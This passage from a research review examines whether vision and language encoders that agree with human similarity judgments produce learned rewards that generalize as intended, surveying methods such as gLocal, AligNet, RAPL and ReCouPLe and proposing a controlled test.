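DreamSim, also from 2023, changes the encoder itself. Its developers collected human similarity judgments on synthetic images, then fine-tuned encoders such as CLIP on them (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*). They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added weights. The judgments concern finer visual differences than the THINGS choices do.

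*When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned several encoders on triplets of this kind. The encoders became better at counting objects, dividing a picture into regions, estimating depth and retrieving pictures of the same object, but worse at some standard classification tasks with natural images. A likely reason is that people judging such triplets pay attention to layout, position and camera angle, which matter for counting and depth but much less for naming a species. A coffee robot might benefit more from these judgments than from THINGS choices, because its reward depends on where things are.

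### Judgments from a teacher model

People have judged only 1,854 THINGS pictures in this way, far fewer than encoders are trained on. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a teacher model to imitate human judgments and used it to generate judgments for many more pictures. The teacher was SigLIP, an encoder trained on captioned pictures, with a linear transform much like gLocal's. The transform was trained on estimated probabilities of each human choice, so it also captured which triplets people find difficult. It raised the teacher's agreement with THINGS choices from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the noise ceiling of 66.7%.

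The researchers used the teacher's vectors to sort ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures into 500 clusters. They drew 10 million triplets, typically with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to assign a probability to each possible choice. They then fine-tuned other encoders, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values. They call the method AligNet.

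To test it, they collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The triplets showed pictures from three different categories, three pictures from the same category, or two pictures from one category and one from another. On the triplets with three categories, the students' agreement with the majority rose from 35–57% to 66–69%, compared with 62% for an individual participant's agreement with the majority of the others. Gains were smaller on triplets from a single category, where one student did not improve.

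The students also generalized better. With one labelled picture per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. It rose for every student on four tests with new subcategories, and by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. A preprint of the paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), reports an average gain of 2.6 points across several variants of ImageNet, but mixed results on corrupted pictures and renditions such as drawings and sculptures.

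Some of the improvement might come from learning from a strong teacher, whether or not the teacher resembles people. The preprint tests this for human agreement by repeating the procedure with the original SigLIP, without the transform, as the teacher. The table gives agreement on the triplets with three categories. ViT-S is a small ImageNet classifier, and ViT-L is a large one.

| Student | Before (%) | Original teacher (%) | Human-aligned teacher (%) |
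|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1 | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 | 57.8 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 |

For the two ImageNet classifiers, about two thirds of the gain appeared without any human judgments. The original teacher agreed with people on only 50.2% of these triplets, less often than every student trained on its answers except DINOv2. Building triplets from clusters probably helped, because it taught the students to keep broad groups of pictures apart. For DINOv2, training on the original teacher's answers lowered agreement, so its whole gain depended on the human judgments.

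The same question arises for accuracy. Encoders already trained on ImageNet improved at one-shot ImageNet classification, so exposure to new pictures cannot explain that gain. But SigLIP had been trained on millions of captioned pictures that the encoders had never seen, and some of that knowledge could have reached them through its answers. gLocal uses no outside teacher, so it avoids this problem, and its smaller gains are easier to attribute to human judgments.

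Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that perfect agreement with people may be undesirable because human judgments contain errors and contradictions. Their models do not account for context or for differences between individuals or cultures.

### A U-shaped relation

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predict that a little more agreement with people can sometimes make a model learn more slowly. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this object or to that one?" The student interprets the answers using its own representation. If the two representations disagree on a fraction ε of such questions, each answer carries

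C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. With 90% agreement, the student needs 1.9 times as many answers as with perfect agreement. With 70% it needs 8.4 times as many, and with 60% about 34 times. At 50%, the answers carry no information at all. Below that, learning becomes easier again, because a student that disagrees on 90% of questions can simply reverse every answer. Plotted against agreement, learning performance is therefore U-shaped.

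Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They measured few-shot accuracy on 100 kinds of object, with between 1 and 80 examples of each, and found the predicted U-shaped relationship between accuracy and agreement with people, with the most human-like models doing best. The pattern also appeared on unusual pictures. By one measure of agreement, the five most human-like models classified 59.9% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 10.3% for the five nearest the average and 30.9% for the five least human-like.

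Those group averages do not account for differences in general ability. The study's correlations, which correct for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, are much more modest. The squared distance between a model's agreement and the average agreement had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24 with accuracy on ImageNet-A and two other shifted test sets. Sucholutsky and Griffiths estimate that agreement can predict about 20% of the variance in one-shot accuracy when the test pictures resemble those used to measure agreement. The relation was weaker for greyscale pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits.

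The experiment supports the theory less directly than the matching shapes suggest. The lowest point in the theory is at 50% agreement, the level expected from random answers, while in the experiment it is at the average agreement of the 491 models, which need not be 50%. Also, no one tells the models in the few-shot tests to reverse the labels, so the theory does not explain how models with low agreement would benefit.

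Differences between families of models might explain the left side of the U instead. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that all models in the BEiT family had very low agreement with people but learned well from few examples. Almost all MobileNets, a family of small models, had low to medium agreement and learned poorly. A designer should therefore not expect to improve an encoder by making it less human-like, although the BEiT models show that an encoder can learn well without resembling people.

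### People and networks learning the same tasks

Demircan and colleagues compared how people and networks learn on tasks closer to reward learning. In one, 91 people saw 120 pictures and decided which of two dinosaurs would like each one as a gift. After each choice, they learned whether they were right. In the other, 82 people chose between two pictures in each of 60 rounds and then saw how many points each was worth. No participant saw the same picture twice, so they had to generalize from the start.

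The hidden rule in both tasks was one of three dimensions of the THINGS embedding, which measure how metallic, food-related or animal-related a picture is. In the first task, pictures above the median on that dimension went to one dinosaur and the rest to the other. In the second, the dimension determined the points, from 0 to 100. People did better than chance in both tasks and improved with practice.

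The researchers then fitted linear models to the vectors of 86 pretrained networks. Before each round, a linear model learned from the pictures and feedback of the earlier rounds and predicted the next category or reward. The researchers measured how well these predictions matched people's choices with

R² = 1 − L_model / L_random,

where L is the negative log likelihood of the choices. A value of 0 means that the network is no better than random guessing at predicting what people will choose, and higher values mean a better fit.

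All but one of the networks predicted people's choices better than chance. CLIP models were the seven best predictors in the category task and the six best in the reward task. Sixteen networks in the category task and seven in the reward task predicted people's choices even better than the features that defined the hidden rules did, so a learner that is human-like in this sense shares some of people's mistakes.

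Demircan and colleagues found that larger networks fitted people's choices better (ρ = 0.48), as did networks trained on more pictures (ρ = 0.52). The strongest predictor of fit was similarity to the task's own features, measured with linear CKA (ρ = 0.67). On this evidence, a designer might reasonably choose the encoder with the highest CKA score.

A more controlled comparison gave the opposite result. It used networks that another team had trained on the same pictures, with the same architectures but different objectives. CLIP's objective matches pictures to captions, while SimCLR's matches different versions of the same picture. The CLIP networks always fitted people's choices better than the SimCLR networks of the same size, and they were also better at the tasks. But the SimCLR networks had the higher CKA with the task's features. They also separated the categories in THINGS more clearly,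 even though clearer separation had predicted a better fit across all the networks.

The correlation of 0.67 therefore does not show that raising an encoder's CKA would make it generalize more like people. Networks in the full set differed in size, data and objective, and any of these could have raised both CKA and the fit. The matched comparison is also imperfect, because the CLIP networks were trained with captions and the SimCLR networks were not. Still, it shows that when architecture and pictures are the same, the encoder with the higher CKA can generalize less like people.

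Demircan and colleagues also tested networks that other researchers had made more human-like with DreamSim, gLocal or Harmonization. Harmonization trains a classifier to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. None of the three methods consistently improved the fit to people's choices over matched networks trained without them, and DreamSim made it worse. However, gLocal and Harmonization did raise accuracy on the tasks on average.

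For a reward model, that second result may matter more. The hidden rule corresponds to what the designers want, and task accuracy measures how well a learner recovers it from limited feedback. The fit to human choices also improves when a network repeats the errors people make while they are still learning. But gLocal had an advantage because it learned from THINGS choices, and the hidden rules came from an embedding of such choices. Its gain in accuracy might be smaller for a rule from another source, and even with this advantage it did not consistently learn more like people.

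How human-like a network appeared also depended on the measure. Across networks, the fit to people's choices correlated with agreement on THINGS triplets at 0.54, or 0.61 after fitting a transform to the triplets. It correlated at only 0.35 with a separate set of similarity judgments, and not at all with the judgments behind DreamSim. Its correlation with agreement about which parts of a picture matter was −0.48. A designer therefore has to decide which kind of judgment is relevant to the reward.

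### Is it human-likeness or general ability?

Larger and better-trained models may be more human-like and more accurate without either property causing the other. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this kind of pattern in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*. Image models with higher ImageNet accuracy had vectors that were more like those of the best model and that better predicted brain activity in people looking at the same photographs.

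All three properties were associated with a low local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a picture's nearest neighbours spread out. Larger models and more training data lowered this dimension, so scale could explain why human-like models often generalize well. However, the study uses brain scans instead of similarity judgments, and its evidence is correlational.

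Larger models do not always match human similarity judgments better. In the AligNet preprint, before fine-tuning, the smallest of three ImageNet classifiers matched 39.3% of human choices in the THINGS dataset and the largest matched 34.8%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Mehta and Bonner (2026) separate human-likeness from ability more directly in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*. They trained networks from scratch on ImageNet with the same architecture and settings, varying only the number of categories. To get eight categories, they took the three directions in which CLIP's vectors varied most and split the pictures at the median of each. A small network trained on these categories agreed with the THINGS judgments better than one trained on the usual 1,000 categories, and better than every large pretrained model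 in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Coarse training on 10,000 pictures, about 1% of the data, also produced better agreement than 1,000-category training on the full dataset.

Since the eight categories came from CLIP, some of the agreement could have come from CLIP's training. But categories that Mehta and Bonner defined by hand, using distinctions such as natural versus artificial and indoor versus outdoor, also beat the 1,000 categories. A small network can therefore get a very high agreement score by learning a few broad distinctions. They point out that recognizing finer categories requires further learning. A high score would be of little use for a reward that depends on such details, for the same reason that similarity judgments dominated by the room contained little information about the tilt of a cup.

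Agreement with human similarity judgments may have benefits other than accuracy. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) extracted features from six image models with sparse autoencoders and tested how well people understood them. In one of the two experiments, participants predicted where in a new picture a feature would be active. They did this more accurately for models that agreed more with THINGS judgments (ρ = 0.84, p = 0.036). Neither ImageNet accuracy (ρ = −0.48, p = 0.33) nor agreement on finer visual similarities was significantly correlated with participants' accuracy. With only six models, these correlations are very uncertain, and a second measure of agreement on broad categories gave a weaker correlation (ρ = 0.71, p = 0.11).

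Comparing the same encoder before and after training on human judgments avoids much of the confounding, because its size and original training data stay the same. In this comparison, gLocal improves the few-shot accuracy of CLIP encoders by 1 to 2 points on average, and by more on broad categories. AligNet's gains are more widespread, but separating the effect of the human judgments from that of the teacher model would require running the same accuracy tests on students trained with the original SigLIP as the teacher.

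## Do rewards learned on human-aligned representations generalize as intended?

Classifying pictures from a few labels is only a stand-in for learning a reward. In more direct tests, researchers train a reward on a human-aligned representation and check how it handles new cases. If the reward does well, the training method may be the reason, but this does not show that designers could have predicted the result by measuring the encoder's agreement with people beforehand.

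### Learning people's ratings of 50 actions

Wynn and colleagues tested such a prediction. They rewrote 50 situations from the justice category of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments, as short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for coffee at a café. For each of ten values, including morality, fairness and enjoyability, 20 people rated the actions from 0 to 100. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were.

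The researchers then built a similarity matrix for each of 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, and their similarities came from the distances between vectors. The other four were GPT models, which rated how related each pair of actions was. A model's alignment score was the Spearman correlation between its similarities and people's. Scores ranged from 0.06 for the simple embedding model doc2vec to 0.40 for GPT-4.

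Each agent used one matrix as its fixed representation and learned one value at a time. It first learned from 25 of the actions over 1,000 rounds. In each round, it saw ten of them, chose one and received people's average rating of it, plus a little noise. It predicted each action's rating from the ratings of similar actions, much as in the Gaussian-process argument. Then it made 1,000 choices among the other 25 actions without feedback. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each model.

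The table shows how strongly alignment correlated with the average rating of the actions the agents chose. The last two columns use alignment scores computed from only some of the pairs.

| Value | Learning, all pairs | Held-out, all pairs | Held-out, pairs of learning actions | Held-out, pairs of a learning and a held-out action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
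| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten values, agents with more human-like similarities chose better among actions they had never tried. As the theory suggests, the best predictor was how closely an agent matched people on the similarities between learning and held-out actions. But computing that score requires people's similarity judgments about the held-out actions, which a designer cannot collect for situations that nobody has foreseen.

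Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all of these correlations. A correlation of 0.23 across 20 models could not be that significant, so they seem to have counted every run separately. With 20 independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level. Six correlations in the "held-out, all pairs" column and all nine positive ones in the last column exceed that threshold. Averaging each model's runs first would probably have raised the correlations, but several models belong to the same families, so the 20 are not fully independent.

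Difficulty is the exception, as a model's closeness to people's similarity judgments did not predict success. Wynn and colleagues suggest that people find different actions difficult, so the average rating does not reflect a shared concept. That may be part of the explanation, but people's similarity judgments do seem to contain information about difficulty. When the agent used them, it chose held-out actions with an average difficulty of 66, compared with 43 when it used similarities based only on the length of the descriptions.

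The length-based similarities come from a control experiment, which also included a reward for choosing actions with long descriptions. While learning this reward, the agent with length-based similarities did better than the one with human similarities (80 against 70), but it did much worse for morality (44 against 80). This suggests that human similarities help with human values in particular. But on held-out actions, the agent with human similarities did slightly better even when the reward was length (48 against 44). Wynn and colleagues found that the length-based agent's results depended heavily on which actions were held out.

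Length is also an easy baseline to beat, because it has almost nothing to do with what an action means. The experiment does not compare human-like representations with equally capable ones that are less human-like. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the highest alignment scores, and doc2vec had one of the two lowest. General ability could therefore explain some of the correlation, as it could for the image networks that Demircan and colleagues studied. It is unlikely to explain all of the correlation, since GPT-3.5 Turbo had a lower alignment score than most of the small embedding models.

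In another experiment, Wynn and colleagues gradually mixed human similarity judgments into each model's own. All the agents improved, which is better evidence of cause and effect because each comparison starts from the same model. But the added judgments included ones about the held-out actions, so the experiment doesn't show that an encoder trained on other judgments would do as well.

Their simulated study provides much weaker support. They gave every action a morality score from −3 to 3 and computed the "human" similarities from those scores. They then replaced some scores with random numbers and gave agents the similarities computed from the altered scores. Alignment correlated with average reward at 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the learning algorithm. This correlation was almost guaranteed, because perfectly aligned similarities already contained the reward. More usefully, agents with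 low enough alignment did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity.

The experiments also examined safety during learning. While learning morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, agents with higher alignment chose slightly more actions rated below 50. According to Wynn and colleagues, these were mostly actions just under the cutoff, and the agents chose far fewer of the worst ones.

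When nine chat models chose actions directly from the text, the task was too easy to distinguish them well. Most made fewer than one immoral choice per run on average, and the correlation between alignment and average reward was only 0.10. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so a test of current ones would need harder choices.

All 50 actions came from one category of one dataset, so the held-out actions were similar in kind to those used for learning. Unlike the case of the laptop and the edge of the table, the experiment was not designed so that a wrong rule would fit the learning actions but fail on the held-out ones. It therefore shows that alignment can predict generalization to similar cases, but not whether alignment would help in learning the intended reward when several rules fit the training data.

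### Tuning an encoder on preferences

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses human feedback to change the encoder itself. Its method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), is for robots whose reward depends on camera images. Such a robot may pick up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle when its owner wants it to hold the edge.

A person ranks three videos of robot behaviour. If they prefer video i to j and j to k, the method assumes that j is more like i than k is. It trains the encoder with the Bradley-Terry formula, using distances instead of rewards:

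P(j is closer to i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))).

If the distances are 0.5 and 1.5, the probability is 73%. In the simulations, training changed only the last layer of an encoder pretrained to classify ImageNet pictures.

The distance between two videos comes from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one video with those of the other. Suppose each video has two frames. The robot's first frame costs 0.1 to match with the other video's first frame and 0.8 with its second. The robot's second frame costs 0.7 and 0.2. Matching the frames in order costs (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15, and the alternative costs 0.75, so the distance is 0.15. (The paper prints the distance with a minus sign, which would reverse the predicted rankings.)

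RAPL uses the same matching to compute the reward. It compares the robot's video with the closest of several videos of good behaviour, and each frame's reward is the negative of its share of the distance between the two videos. In the example, the two frames get −0.05 and −0.10. The encoder thus determines the reward without a separate reward head. But the matching ignores frame order, so the distance between a video and its reverse is zero.

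Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on a simulated Franka robot arm. The simulated user wanted the arm to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. A second version of the task added objects that the arm was supposed to leave alone. RAPL and an ordinary reward model, which predicted a score directly from each image, learned from the same 150 rankings. Other encoders used RAPL's matching method without learning from the rankings. The table shows how strongly each reward correlated with the true reward over the course of 100 videos. In the last column, the reward came from videos of the Franka arm but scored a Kuka arm, which has a different body.

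| Reward | Franka | Franka, extra objects | Kuka |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M, trained on videos of people | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| MVP, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MVP, further trained on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time with the Franka arm, compared with about 10% at most for the other learned rewards. All policies received the true positions of the robot and objects as input, so these differences came from the rewards. With only 25 rankings, RAPL's policies succeeded about 45% of the time. Doubling the ordinary reward model's rankings to 300 helped only slightly.

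RAPL also transferred well to the Kuka arm, where its policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, while the others rarely succeeded. In a simpler simulation, the researchers trained the encoder on videos of a short stick pushing objects and used the reward for a longer stick. The success rate rose from about 60% to 80%, because the longer stick could keep the objects together more easily. The reward evidently did not depend on the short stick's appearance or its limited control over the objects.

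The claim that RAPL needs one-fifth as much human preference data comes from three tasks on a real Franka arm. For each task, a person gave 20 rankings, each comparing several videos of the robot's behaviour. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to generate 200 artificial rankings, on which the researchers fine-tuned the robot's policy. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the policy directly on 100 human rankings. The table shows how often a person judged the resulting behaviour good, in 15 trials per task.

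| Source of the rankings | Human rankings | Cup (%) | Fork (%) | Chips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Made by hand | 100 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| RAPL | 20 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Ordinary reward model | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Ordinary reward model | 60 | 70 | 40 | 40 |

RAPL with 20 rankings and the 100 handmade rankings both led to good behaviour about 67% of the time on average. This supports the claim of a fivefold saving in rankings, but not a fivefold saving over an ordinary reward model. An ordinary reward model with 60 rankings averaged 50%, and 45 trials are too few to clearly distinguish 50% from 67%. RAPL's advantage over an ordinary reward model with the same 20 rankings is much larger and more certain.

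Tian and colleagues define alignment as agreement between the robot's encoder and the person about which of two videos is more like a third. They do not report this agreement on new videos for any encoder, so their results show that a method worked but not whether higher agreement predicts success. The correlations with the true reward are a poor substitute because they measure the finished reward. These correlations also predicted success inconsistently, since the ordinary reward model had a correlation of 0.38 on the first task but failed there about as often as rewards with correlations near zero.

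RAPL also leaves the preferences themselves ambiguous. If all the videos came from the old table, an encoder that compared paths by closeness to the edge would fit the coffee robot's rankings as well as one that compared them by closeness to the laptop.

### Adding reasons to preferences

A person could resolve this ambiguity by explaining why they prefer a path. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such explanations in a method called ReCouPLe. In the paper's main example, people always prefer a robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. A reward model cannot infer from these choices whether size or colour matters.

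A frozen language model turns the description of the task into a vector θ and the stated reason into a vector ψ. A trainable encoder turns the robot's path into a vector φ, and the reward is φ · θ. ReCouPLe divides φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward divides in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. One loss trains r∥ alone to predict the person's preference. Another penalizes the squared difference between the two paths' r⊥ values, so that r⊥ cannot explain the preference. A looser version only requires r∥ to differ more between the paths than r⊥ does. A further term keeps r∥ from making up the whole reward.

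Suppose ψ is (1, 0) and θ is (0.8, 0.6), and the encoder has learned to put size in the first entry and colour in the second. The large red box has the vector (2, 3) and a reward of 3.4, and the small blue box has (1, 1) and a reward of 1.4. If the colours are swapped, the large blue box has (2, 1) and a reward of 2.2, while the small red box has (1, 3) and a reward of 2.6, so the small box wrongly ranks higher. The penalty on the original pair is (1.8 − 0.6)² = 1.44. If training removes the penalty by setting the second entry to 2 for both colours, the large box gets 2.8 and the small box gets 2.0, whatever their colours.

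The example assumes that size is already in the first entry, but the losses do not guarantee this. The encoder does not initially link the word "larger" to what a large box looks like, so colour could end up in the part along the reason. The experiments prevented this by using several tasks. The larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when it had to place it in a bin. The reason in both tasks was that the cube is larger, and colour alone could not explain the preferences in both. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the reason would not have ruled out colour.

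The table shows accuracy on new pairs of paths. In the first two columns, the researchers swapped the colours for the test. In the last column, they trained rewards on three other robot tasks and tested them on a task that had no preference data. The models in the last three rows also learned from reasons.

| Reward model | Picking up (%) | Placing (%) | New task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 54.0 | 83.0 | – |
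| Trained on several tasks | 60.0 | 82.0 | 54.7 |
| Reason as an extra prediction target | 62.0 | 80.0 | 55.3 |
| ReCouPLe | 82.0 | 94.0 | 66.3 |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3 | 80.7 | 62.7 |

Hwang and colleagues claim up to 1.5 times the accuracy after a shift, which matches their result for picking up a cube (82% against 54%). The ratio is 1.4 when compared with the model trained on several tasks without reasons. Accuracy improved less on the new task, but they report that policies trained on the reward did up to twice as well.

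With four cube tasks instead of two, ReCouPLe lost nearly all its advantage, averaging 87.8% against 86.4% for the model without reasons. The difference was much larger, 98.5% against 70.5%, when the models received camera images instead of lists of positions, sizes and colours. Giving a model the reasons is not enough on its own, since accuracy after the colour swap in the two-task experiment fell from about 87% to 73% without the penalty on the remainder or a similar constraint.

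ReCouPLe does not need a reason for every comparison. With reasons for a quarter of the pairs, it still ranked 78.3% of the colour-swapped pairs correctly in the picking task. Using sixteen different wordings of the reason raised accuracy from 82.0% to 86.7%. But all of these reasons were artificial: in the cube tasks they were always correct, and in the other tasks a program sampled them from the components of the true reward. Real people may give vague reasons or mention something that did not affect their choice.

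Hwang and colleagues did not measure how well the encoders agreed with people before training the rewards, so their results are also evidence for a method, not for an agreement score. They found that a reward's accuracy on the new task correlated at 0.92 with the success of the resulting policy, but measuring this accuracy is a behavioural test of the finished reward and requires preferences from the new situation.

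### Predicting generalization before training

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) show how to test a score properly. They trained 240 encoders on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube, measured the encoders' properties, and froze them. They then trained 11,520 policies that used the frozen encoders and tested these policies with new cube colours, with a ball instead of the cube, and on a real robot.

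One of their scores was the accuracy of a small network that learned to read facts such as the cube's position from an encoder's vectors and was then tested on colours left out of its training. The score reliably predicted how well policies built on the encoder would generalize, and training the small network took about a thousandth of the computing needed to learn the easier of the two robot tasks. But it measured whether known facts remained readable after a change, not whether the encoder's representations resembled people's. The researchers also specified the policies' reward themselves, so the study does not test whether a learned reward generalizes.

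Liu and colleagues made a similar prediction for language models. They chose 64 sets of six values and measured how similar the values in each set were in a model's activations. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each set, inserted a response that violated those values into a conversation, and checked whether the copy still kept to them. Copies trained on more similar values tended to be more robust (ρ = 0.43), whereas the similarity of the values' written descriptions had no clear relation to robustness (ρ = 0.12). This is evidence that activations can help predict the effects of training. However, the study compares values within one model rather than comparing the model with people, and it tests policies, not reward models.

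### A decisive test

A decisive test would need many encoders that are equally capable but agree with people to different degrees. Matching encoders by size would not ensure that they are equally capable. *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap* (2025) scored 23 image encoders on how similarly they represented simulated and real scenes and how well a linear readout could recover a robot's actions, and larger encoders were not consistently better. An encoder's intended purpose is also an unreliable guide to its capability. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023), the best encoder designed for robot manipulation ranked seventh.

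Researchers could train several copies of the same model from different random seeds, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. They could leave some copies unchanged, train others on human similarity judgments, and train the rest on the same judgments with the answers shuffled, to control for the effects of extra training. They would then keep only encoders that did about equally well on general tests and on ordinary held-out comparisons. To test the score as well as the method, they would check whether the score predicted differences among encoders trained the same way.

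Researchers would have to record every score before training any rewards, using different items from those in the final test. Besides each encoder's general similarity to humans, they could score how well it represents the features that matter for the task, and how well probes for those features work on new scenes. They could then test whether general similarity adds anything to these more specific measures.

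The researchers would train all rewards on the same comparisons, chosen to fit at least two rules. In the coffee example, the laptop would always be at the edge of the table. The researchers could first freeze the encoders and train only linear heads, then repeat the experiment while training the encoders too. In the held-out cases, the laptop would be away from the edge, and people would rank the new paths.

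The researchers would then optimize policies against each reward and have people judge the results. An automated judge would be cheaper but could share the reward's errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues selected the answers that one reward model scored highest, other reward models built on the same pretrained model also gave them inflated scores, relative to reward models from different pretraining runs. Training policies on a reward increased the disagreement between reward models, so testing the rewards only before optimization would not be enough.

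If the encoders still differed in capability, the analysis would have to allow for it. Suppose alignment correlates with generalization at 0.6 and with capability at 0.7, and capability correlates with generalization at 0.8. The correlation between alignment and generalization at a fixed level of capability is then

(0.6 − 0.7 · 0.8) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.09.

A correlation about as high as the one Wynn and colleagues found for morality could therefore almost disappear.

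The test would also need more encoders than their study had. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level requires about 29 independent encoders, and a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85. Repeated runs of one encoder do not count as additional encoders, and copies of the same pretrained model count only partly. Fitting linear heads to that many frozen encoders takes little computing, but optimizing policies takes far more. Träuble and colleagues used about 0.6 GPU-years for their encoders and 87 processor-years to train and test their policies. Researchers could reduce the computing needed by testing every reward on the held-out cases but optimizing policies only for a sample of encoders, chosen in advance to cover the full range of alignment scores.
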